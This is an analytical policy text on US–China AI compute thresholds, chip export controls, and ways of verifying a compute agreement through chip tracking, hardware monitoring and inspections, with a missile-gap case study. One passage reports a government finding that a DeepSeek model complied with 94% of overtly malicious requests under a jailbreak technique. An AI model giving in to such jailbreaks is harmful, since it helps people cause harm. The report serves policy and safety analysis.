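Less is known about the Chinese models of 2026. Moonshot, a Beijing company, lists 32 billion active parameters for its Kimi K2.5. To reach 10^26 FLOP in pre-training, the model would have needed to process about 520 trillion tokens, 35 times as many as DeepSeek-V3, so its pre-training almost certainly used far less compute than that. Other Chinese models may have used more compute than Kimi K2.5. Anthropic cites government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on American chips banned from sale to China, but the size of the training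 run can't be determined from the type of chip.

The leading American developers rarely publish the numbers either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, which implies that Grok 4 has almost 2.9 trillion. If Grok 4 used all of them on every token and trained on as much text as DeepSeek-V3, its pre-training took about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If it used only a tenth of them, the figure is about 2.6 × 10^25. The parameter count alone therefore doesn't establish whether Grok 4 passed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, though reinforcement learning adds to either total and makes that more likely.

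### Which companies would a common number bind?

Neither a reporting threshold of 10^26 nor the European threshold of 10^25 would have caught DeepSeek-V3. If the two governments exchanged declarations at 10^26, Washington might hand over a list of large American runs and receive a very short list in return, even if China reported honestly. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 would have caught DeepSeek-V3. But fewer than 900 H100-class chips can complete a run of that size in 100 days, so the lower threshold would also cover many smaller companies.

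China's exemption might not last. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100-class chips for 100 days, which is around 1% of ChinaTalk's estimate for the country. The number of chips one company can use together matters more. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips by November 2026, according to the Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so 10,000 of them would take about 290 days to complete the run. Another 600,000 were in Hong Kong, not yet permitted to enter mainland China. If a single cluster could use them all, it would finish the same run in about five days. One Chinese customs decision could therefore do more to bring Chinese companies above the threshold than years of growth in domestic chipmaking.

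Suppose instead that a cap barred both countries from training a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, which takes about 290,000 H100-class chips for 100 days. If each country used all its chips for such runs, China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents could carry out nine at once, and the United States, with three-quarters of a world total of 20 million, could carry out about 50. China could match the largest American model, which is why American critics fear that a cap would help it catch up. But American companies could still test many more ideas below the cap and run many more copies of the finished models.

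Under a permanent cap, China would also give up the chance to overtake the United States later by building larger models on its own chips. The AI Futures Project thinks China might make significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if Washington enforces its controls well. A cap of two or three years would mostly take away an advantage the United States has now. If American companies had already trained models above the cap, they would keep a lead that China could no longer legally match, unless the agreement required the companies to retire those models.

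### Export controls and the fear of containment

Chinese officials will judge any American proposal about compute alongside American chip controls, which have been both loosened and tightened during 2026. In January, the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming denial, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The conditions in the Federal Register capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Chinese buyers also had to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

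Washington licensed sales of the chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports to encourage companies to use domestic processors. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product line in one quarter, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Bessent has pointed to a lack of Chinese orders, but the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong suggest that Beijing's import policy, rather than weak demand from Chinese companies, was at least part of the obstacle.

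A Commerce Department rule of 16 November covers chips that Chinese companies use but don't own. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This unit is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 750 H100s, the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 because it counts chips more advanced than the H100.

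That is a low limit. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s could complete about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days and would need about four months to train a model like DeepSeek-V3. The rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between sites. It also applies to a data centre that already has the chips and later starts renting them to Chinese companies. Operators who already serve such companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date, 19 November, to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

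According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to the United Arab Emirates and, with an exception for certain American companies, to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It formally rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide chip licensing scheme that the government had never enforced.

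A Chinese lawyer might be most troubled by how Washington interpreted its older rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, had advised that export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. The bureau had also supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought the bill was necessary. It now holds that renting restricted chips to Chinese companies has broken American rules since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). As with the ban on the H20 in 2025, Washington changed a compute rule after companies had relied on it.

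Beijing called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Chen Hong of East China Normal University described American policy as "technological containment against China", but he blamed the rule's haste on domestic pressure and rivalry between departments (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*).

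These controls make reporting harder in practice. A Chinese declaration of computing clusters would show where the clusters are and which chips they use, and American export officials could use it to find smuggled chips or rented capacity. Washington could promise to keep the declarations from those officials, but Congress would probably object, and Beijing might not believe the promise.

Still, the two governments kept talking after the November rule. Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen two days after the announcement. The Chinese account of their talks left out chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, and promised more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". Beijing may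 therefore be willing to discuss compute, especially if talks could give it some protection from further controls.

### Why training compute is becoming a weaker guide

Efficiency gains can be large. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model, achieves results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks, and credits pruning, deduplication and careful selection of data. A dense model of that size could train on 50 trillion tokens and stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, not counting reinforcement learning. The smaller model may not match Grok 4 on other tasks, so these results do not prove a 90-fold gain in efficiency.

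A fixed threshold can become outdated within a few years. Suppose that a worrying capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. The table shows how much compute it would take in later years if efficiency doubled or tripled annually. The true rate is disputed, and these are round numbers for illustration.

| Years from now | Compute needed, doubling | Compute needed, tripling | H100-class chips for 100 days, tripling |
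|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 |

If efficiency tripled each year, a developer could build the worrying model after three years with only slightly more compute than DeepSeek-V3 used. A threshold still at 10^26 would be 27 times too high to cover it. Over the same period, the largest training runs might grow 64-fold, at the fourfold annual rate Heim and Koessler gave in 2024. The threshold would then cover many ordinary commercial models but not the dangerous one it was meant to catch.

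Efficiency does not necessarily cancel the American advantage. Anthropic argues that developers need compute to discover better algorithms, so the country with more chips also finds more improvements. The AI Futures Project agrees, but adds that algorithmic secrets leak quickly between companies and countries. If so, Chinese developers can benefit from American discoveries without running all the experiments behind them.

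Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, helps the country with fewer chips more directly. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, and says this lets them reach near-frontier capability at a fraction of the cost. It accepts that distillation still requires a minimum amount of compute. Distillation also makes it hard to decide which compute a threshold should count. If a company spends 3 × 10^24 FLOP on a student model that learns from a 3 × 10^26 FLOP teacher, counting only the student's training misses most of the compute behind its abilities. To count the teacher's training as well, the company would have to know a figure that its American competitor keeps secret.

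Reinforcement learning can change a model a great deal without another large pre-training run. DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning models on the base model of V3. According to Anthropic, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one of them, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American reference models. These figures don't measure capability, since a model may agree to help with something it can't do well. But a model whose pre-training fell far below 10^26 FLOP had much weaker safeguards than its American competitors.

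Developers can also use more compute when they run a model, by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies. Producing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one. With the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, its owner could therefore generate about 44 trillion tokens, and none of that compute would count toward a training threshold. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes businesses that pay for large amounts of reasoning on complex tasks and use cheap open models (ones that anyone can download) for routine work. Run-time compute favours the country with more chips, so a rule that excluded it would leave much of the American advantage in place.

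### Alternatives to a single number

The simplest fix is to revise the threshold every year. Both governments could probably accept an annual review in principle, but they might disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, while growth in ordinary commercial models is a reason to raise it. China might prefer a threshold high enough that its developers stay under it, and American companies would also like a high one because they would file fewer reports. American security officials would want one low enough to cover Chinese models. If every change needed both governments' consent, a disagreement could leave the old threshold in place, so the agreement would need a default, such as an automatic adjustment or an expiry date. A lower threshold would also be harder to check, because smaller training runs fit into smaller data centres.

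A cluster-size trigger would require the owner of a large computing cluster to report it whatever its use, so the trigger would cover reinforcement learning and run-time compute as well as pre-training. A cluster is easier to check than a training run because a large data centre needs buildings, cooling and a power supply. The November rule shows that Washington is willing to regulate capacity and count linked sites together, although a limit of 750 chips would be far too low for an exchange about frontier models. A limit near 29,000 H100-equivalents would correspond to a threshold of 10^26.

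Beijing would find this trigger harder to accept while it feared that Washington would use the reports to enforce export controls. The United States would have to list more clusters, which could expose commercial plans. A threshold in megawatts would also affect Chinese owners sooner than one in operations per second if Chinese chips used more electricity for the same work. Clusters in other countries would need a reporting rule too. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA, so host countries might supply some of this information even if Beijing did not.

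Capability tests would measure the danger most directly, since they would catch an efficient or distilled model however little compute its developer used. Rhodium Group thinks shared fear of AI-enabled cyberattacks is pushing both governments toward a common framework for deciding who may have access to frontier models. Each government could test its own companies' models and tell the other which broad category each model fell into, without revealing the model or the details of the tests.

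But the results would be the hardest to check. A developer could submit a weaker version or train its model to fail, and neither government would want the other to examine its best cyber model. Chinese open-weight models are a partial exception, because American testers can download them without anyone's permission. That makes China more transparent than the United States in this respect, though Anthropic says Chinese labs increasingly keep their best models private.

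A trigger based on a developer's revenue or spending would be easy to check for listed companies and would spare universities and small firms. Both governments already know their largest AI companies, so neither would give away much by accepting it. But a small company can build an important model. The AI Futures Project estimates that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced compute, and a rule based on sales could miss it. Private companies can also move spending between subsidiaries, and a military laboratory may have no revenue at all.

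Combining triggers can correct some of these faults. A rule that required a developer to report only when it met every condition would spare more companies but leave more gaps. If any one condition were enough, a company could not avoid reporting simply by staying just below a compute threshold. The United States and China could start by exchanging information about large clusters, which are easier to check, and add any model that either government's tests placed in a dangerous category. Training compute would remain useful as an early warning.

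This combination would make a reporting regime less one-sided, because a Chinese model below 10^26 FLOP could still qualify. It would help much less with a compute cap, because the United States would still have more chips for everything the cap allowed, and China would still want the right to build larger models once it had enough chips of its own.

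## Can compliance be checked without trust?

Whether a rule covers large clusters or training runs, a government that wants to check it has to establish facts that its rival may want to hide. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into four claims that an inspector would have to confirm:

- The declared training runs took place as described.
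- The models, data and code in those runs obeyed the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- No large data centre, or scattered collection of chips, is missing from the declarations.

If all four claims are true, the country can't have broken the rule on a large scale, by which Baker and colleagues mean thousands of advanced chips running for months. A country that wants to cheat has to defeat only one of the four checks and will presumably choose the weakest. So the chance of catching it, d in the game described earlier, is roughly the chance that the weakest check catches it. The paper comes mostly from RAND, an American research organisation, and has not had formal peer review.

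### Finding and counting the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these factories could record each chip and track it to a data centre.

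This works less well for Huawei's chips. The company makes them in China, so Washington could count them reliably only with Beijing's help.

Chips already in use are harder to find. There are about 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. But Epoch has matched only 15% to particular data centres. It looked only for large sites and used only public sources, so intelligence agencies probably know more. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace all but about a million chips. This gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but a million H100-class chips could still complete a run of 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days.

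The chip count would also have to be more accurate in the United States than in China. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would occupy about 1% of China's chips but only about 0.2% of America's, so Chinese inspectors would find it harder than American ones to rule out a hidden run of that size.

Declared sites are simpler to check. Inspectors visit, count the chips, install cameras and return to check that none have left. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can also tour a site by video, telling the operator where to point the camera. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calls this method relatively established.

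In future, chips might report their own locations. A chip would exchange signals with servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far the chip was from each server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart think chips need better security before governments can rely on this method.

### What did the chips do?

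Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, each a largely separate way to confirm all four claims. Three use technology to observe the chips, and three rely on people.

The most direct layer of verification uses security features inside the AI chips. With secure boot, a chip starts only if its system software is an approved version, and that software could keep a signed record of everything the chip ran. An inspector could use the record to spot a false declaration or an undeclared training run. A related feature, Confidential Computing, would let an inspector test a model and learn only the result, without revealing anything about the test questions to the developer. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have all built or announced versions of Confidential Computing. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology organisation,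 to run confidential safety tests.

Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips would resist a government determined to tamper with them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of these technologies. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after a sale, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

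The inspector also has to trust the company that designed the chip, and the owner has to trust that the monitoring features do nothing else. A 2025 dispute showed how little of this trust exists. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in its H20 chip, hidden functions that could let an outsider track the chip or shut it down. The regulator mentioned calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors.

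Beijing's preference for domestic chips gave it a commercial reason to encourage suspicion of Nvidia. But it could make the same accusation against any agreement to put American monitoring functions in chips in Chinese data centres. Its case would be stronger against chips that need regular permission to run, which Baker and colleagues also discuss, because whoever grants permission can shut the chips down. American inspectors would have similar doubts about records signed by Huawei's chips.

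Separate devices avoid some of these problems. A network tap copies some of the data that passes between chips or servers, and an inspector compares it with what the declared work should have produced. A large secret training run would create traffic that the declarations didn't explain. Operators could add taps to existing data centres, but engineers would have to redesign the hardware that connects the chips to capture everything they exchange. If the traffic is encrypted, the inspector also needs the key.

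Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about a related device, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They expect most other methods to need years of research.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would put the tap on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Their system has four steps:

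1. A gateway captures all the data that enters or leaves. It rewrites the parts of each data packet's header where someone could hide a message.
2. The gateway computes hashes of the data and sends only those to the inspector. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone with the original data can reproduce, but from which nobody can feasibly work out the data.
3. The operator stores the original data.
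4. The inspector later picks some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work and reports whether the declaration was accurate.

The operator can watch the line that carries the hashes and confirm that nothing else goes to the inspector. Neither side has to trust a processor the other controls, which is useful because nobody can reliably prove that a complex chip contains no hidden functions.

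Random checks are an efficient way to catch false records. If a fraction f of the records is false, the chance that k checks will find at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If one record in every thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. Reruns are difficult because the same AI computation can produce slightly different results each time. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Their paper presents a design and reports no trial results. If guards or cameras ensured there was no other way out, the gateway would make it hard to send the results of a secret training run out through the cables, but it would not prevent the run itself.

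Analogue sensors, such as power meters, are simpler than network taps but less precise. An inspector would first rerun random pieces of a declared training run on trusted chips to check that it happened. The sensors would then show whether the data centre had used much more power than its declared work required. Suppose these measurements left 5% of the chips in a 100,000-chip data centre unaccounted for. Those 5,000 chips could perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is well below a threshold of 10^26 but 17 times a threshold of 10^24.

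Baker and colleagues think that precise measurements might require one sensor for every AI chip, or millions in total. One per server rack would be cheaper but leave a larger margin of error. The two governments would also need a small computing centre that both could guard, where inspectors could do the reruns. Funding for this kind of research has been modest so far. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for secure devices attached to AI chips, and funders announced another $2–10 million in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly.

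The other three layers need little new technology. Whistleblower programmes would offer employees a confidential way to report violations, perhaps with a reward. Regular meetings with inspectors would make it harder for employers to silence whistleblowers. In interviews, inspectors would question staff on an agreed list of subjects and look for inconsistencies. Intelligence agencies would keep using informants, intercepted communications and hacking, without needing the other country's permission.

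All three depend on large projects being hard to keep secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a government could staff a secret project with a smaller group of loyal people and watch them closely, and it would need even fewer as AI became able to do more of the engineering. Employees may also be too frightened to talk. A Chinese engineer who reported a state project to American inspectors would take an enormous risk, and an American who reported a classified project to Chinese inspectors could go to prison.

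Several weak checks can add up to a useful one. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 20% chance of exposing a violation, together they would have a 49% chance. That is above the one-third needed to deter cheating in the game, if the discovery comes in time. But the chances are probably not independent, because a small and loyal team would be hard to expose by any of these methods.

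### Undeclared sites and the level of the threshold

Satellites can usually find a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts (MW), enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a cluster of this size fits in a fairly small building but needs cooling equipment that such buildings rarely have. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks more ordinary, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container.

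Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW. Analysts could examine every one of these. But between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much electricity.

The table applies these figures to four possible thresholds. It assumes the same chips and utilisation as the earlier calculations, and ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total.

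| Threshold (FLOP) | H100-class chips for 100 days | Approximate power | Share of China's chips | Can satellites find a site that nobody has tried to hide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.3 MW | 0.01% | Very unlikely |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 3 MW | 0.1% | Unreliable |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 MW | 1% | Usually |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 290 MW | 10% | Very likely |

The 10 MW limit comes from a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but a country that breaks an agreement will try to hide what it is doing. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site near the upper end would be hard to conceal. They don't examine how the United States and China would check each other.

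A developer could use fewer chips for longer. With 9,000 H100s, just under the satellite limit, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 11 months. That would give whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more time to discover the run, but satellites might never detect it. A developer could also spread the work over several small sites, which is getting easier as distributed training improves. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips.

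More efficient algorithms make the problem worse. If efficiency tripled every year, a threshold that started at 10^26 would have to fall below the satellite limit in about a year to keep covering the same dangerous capability.

### A ban at 10^24

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, proposes one of the most demanding agreements. It would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of existing models above 10^23. To train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer's government would have to report all the training code and data beforehand, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list.

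The cap is lower than the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. They set it low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will make models trained with the same amount of compute more capable.

To enforce the cap, the draft limits how many chips anyone can keep outside a monitored facility. The limit is 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each government would have 120 days to declare every larger cluster and move it into a monitored facility. It would then update its list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved AI chips.

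The 16-chip limit is effective if developers obey it. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. (Scher and colleagues estimate about a week for 10^22, assuming the chips run at peak speed.) But a developer who secretly kept 290 chips could reach 10^24 in 100 days.

Scher and colleagues call verification practical because frontier AI requires thousands of specialised chips, but their cap is far below the frontier. To rule out one forbidden run in China, inspectors would have to account for all but one in every 10,000 chips there, including smuggled ones. A count that accurate seems implausible in either country.

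The draft combines satellites with chip tracking, electricity records, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which one country demands access to a suspicious site in another. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would approve these inspections, and its proactive decisions would require consensus. Taken on their own, those two rules would let either country block an inspection of its own territory.

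Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, since efficiency gains would otherwise make the cap too high. Inspectors would then have to monitor researchers' work as well as chip use. The draft's supporters think the danger of human extinction justifies these controls, but they admit that neither government currently has the political will. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the stricter parts later.

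Koopmanschap and Barten found three other proposals with higher caps, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27, which would be easier to verify. Breaking a cap of 10^27 would take a thousand times as many chips as breaking one of 10^24 in the same period. Nobody can say with confidence whether a cap that high would prevent the disasters that Scher and colleagues fear.

### What an inspection gives away

A government may reject an effective check because it reveals too much. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a country is complying, but not so much that it weakens the country's security. If no level of access meets both conditions, two rivals can fail to reach an agreement that they would both prefer to an arms race.

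The location and rough size of a large data centre are often already public, although a full list could expose military sites and smuggled chips. Proof of what the chips did is much more sensitive because it may include the model's weights, training data and code, which a competitor could use to copy the model. Baker and colleagues therefore consider declarations of who owns computing power less sensitive than declarations of how they use it.

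Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, explain in *Dual Use Deception* why some technologies make the dilemma worse. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to tell them apart. If the technology is also deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces, that access exposes many secrets unrelated to the agreement.

Data centres are hard to inspect for two reasons. The same chips can run a shopping assistant or help plan a military operation, and the two uses look much the same from outside the building. A cloud company may also store the files of thousands of businesses and a defence ministry in one place, so an inspection inside could expose secrets. Two methods in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* show the trade-off between learning more and intruding less. An inspector can compare a customer's declared use of chips with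 its line of business without intruding much, but a customer with a plausible story would pass. An audit of how much computing power a cloud provider supplies to each customer would reveal more, but the paper rates it as novel and relatively invasive.

Defenders of verification reply that technology can prove compliance without revealing secrets. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway is meant to do this by showing the inspector only hashes and a verdict. Confidential Computing could do the same if chipmakers can make it secure enough.

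Another, cruder method needs no access to code. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips and restricting the connections between them. Each group could still run trained models to answer users' questions, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. A group of 128 H100s would need about seven and a half months to reach 10^24 FLOP by itself and about 62 years to reach 10^26. If the threshold were high, the restricted connections would therefore be strong evidence that the site was not training a forbidden model, while revealing almost nothing else about what it was doing. However, the operator could no longer use the site for large training runs that the agreement allowed.

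These methods soften the trade-off at declared sites, but difficulties remain. A test that only returns "pass" or "fail" protects secrets well, but someone has to write it before knowing how the other side will try to fool it. Human inspectors can follow up on suspicious results, but they learn more secrets as they do. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually investigate this way and then have their memories wiped, although both governments would have to trust the auditor. The devices could also be used for spying or sabotage, so both sides would need to examine their designs and take random samples apart.

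Privacy-preserving technology does much less to reveal undeclared sites. A hash can't prove that a warehouse contains no AI chips, so someone has to go inside. The most suspicious buildings may be military ones that a government would refuse to open even if it had obeyed the agreement. Better cryptography therefore barely eases the trade-off for hidden data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding these sites to be the first part of verification to fail as thresholds drop.

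### What the two governments could check now

Parallel national rules require no inspections. Each government can read the other's laws and public reports, though it may not know how strictly the other enforces them. Under incident notification, a government can investigate the reports it receives, but it can't confirm that the other government reported every incident. It could detect an unreported incident only if the incident left traces outside the country where it began.

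The two governments could partly check each other's declarations without entering each other's data centres. If they exchanged lists of clusters above 10 MW, each could compare the other's list with satellite images, chip sales and its own intelligence. Each would have a reasonable chance of noticing that a large site was missing, unless the other had worked hard to hide it, but little chance of discovering that a training run declared at 8 × 10^25 FLOP had used 2 × 10^26.

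The two governments could verify declarations of large clusters now if both admitted inspectors to count chips and install cameras. The main obstacle is political. Verifying lists of training runs will take longer, because it would require monitoring devices that both sides accept and a shared centre for rerunning the work. Even the device that Scher and Thiergart find most promising would take up to two years to design and test before installation in data centres could begin.

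Neither government could verify a compute cap today without very intrusive access. A cap of 10^24 FLOP could not be verified because the hidden clusters that could break it are too small to find. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would be more realistic, since few countries could hide the 290,000 chips needed to break it. But the United States and China will both have declared data centres large enough to break that cap, and inspectors can't yet confirm what the chips there are doing without also seeing much that they don't need to. Until they can, the surest way to prove that a large cluster isn't training a forbidden model is to restrict its connections or switch it off.

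## When does information from a rival reduce worst-case assumptions, and when does it make a race worse?

Even a verified list of large clusters could either calm the two governments or alarm them, depending on what it showed. The United States would have one less reason to race if the list proved that China had no secret project, but it might have a new reason if China turned out to be only a few weeks behind.

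### How planners arrive at the worst case

Suppose American officials think there is a 10% chance that China is secretly building a dangerous model. If they prepare for it, by building faster and testing less, they lose 1. If they don't prepare and the project exists, they lose 20. Their expected loss from not preparing is 10% × 20 = 2, which is more than 1, so they prepare even though they think the project probably doesn't exist. With these invented numbers, they would prepare at any probability above 5%. If they stood to lose 100 instead of 20, they would prepare at anything above 1%.

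Secrecy makes it hard to lower the probability that far. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to encourage secrecy, so a race could hide evidence that might slow it down.

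Officials also have personal reasons to assume the worst. An analyst who misses a real weapon may face an inquiry, but one who predicts a weapon that never appears can say the rival changed its plans. A high estimate can also bring budgets and contracts to the military services and companies that would build the response.

Steps each country takes for its own safety then make the other feel less safe and respond in kind, a problem known as the security dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most severe when attack has the advantage over defence and states can't tell each other's offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI clusters meet the second condition because the same chips can serve either purpose, but they meet the first only if a short lead in AI is worth a great deal. If American officials respond to a 10% suspicion by building more data centres,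 Chinese officials may become more suspicious and build more of their own, which would seem to confirm the American fear.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead of them in long-range missiles, but this "missile gap" turned out not to exist.

The fear began in August 1957, when the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could reach the United States. It launched the first two satellites that autumn. In December, American analysts estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). In February 1960 they lowered the forecast to 140–200 launchers by mid-1961. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that Soviet factories were "turning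 out missiles like sausages" (quoted in Emery-Xu et al.).

The analysts knew a good deal about the missile's performance because they could monitor its test flights, but they knew very little about how many the Soviets had built. In a draft briefing note of February 1961, the CIA's Sherman Kent called the evidence on production and deployment fragmentary. He wrote that the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers but felt they had no choice, because nothing else threatened American security as much.

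The analysts also reasoned that the Soviets might have undiscovered missile sites. This was sensible while American intelligence could see so little of the country, but it meant that an unsuccessful search barely lowered the estimate. In April 1960, a group of intelligence officers told the CIA's director that the only operational ICBM site was the test range at Tyuratam. The forecast had hardly changed by the presidential election that November.

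Different parts of the government also saw different threats. According to the CIA history, the Air Force often recorded a higher estimate than the agreed one and the Army a lower one. Gresham writes in a Warfare History Network article that the services' opinions often took precedence over the CIA's analysis until the late 1950s. The June 1961 national estimate (CIA, 1961) still included separate positions from the State Department, the Army and the Navy.

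Photographs from Corona, an American spy satellite, helped to settle the matter that year. According to Military Wiki, the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy personally examined the pictures in January and found no launchers, although Soviet launchers were large and easy to spot. By September, analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, which reproduces their estimate, lists five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes. The analysts had not suspected two of these locations, and they ruled out many others that they had suspected. Secret agents and intercepted communications also contributed, according to a CIA history (1975).

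| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961, agreed view | 10–25 launchers at the time, 75–125 in mid-1963 |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | About 50 launchers in mid-1961, about 250 in mid-1963 |

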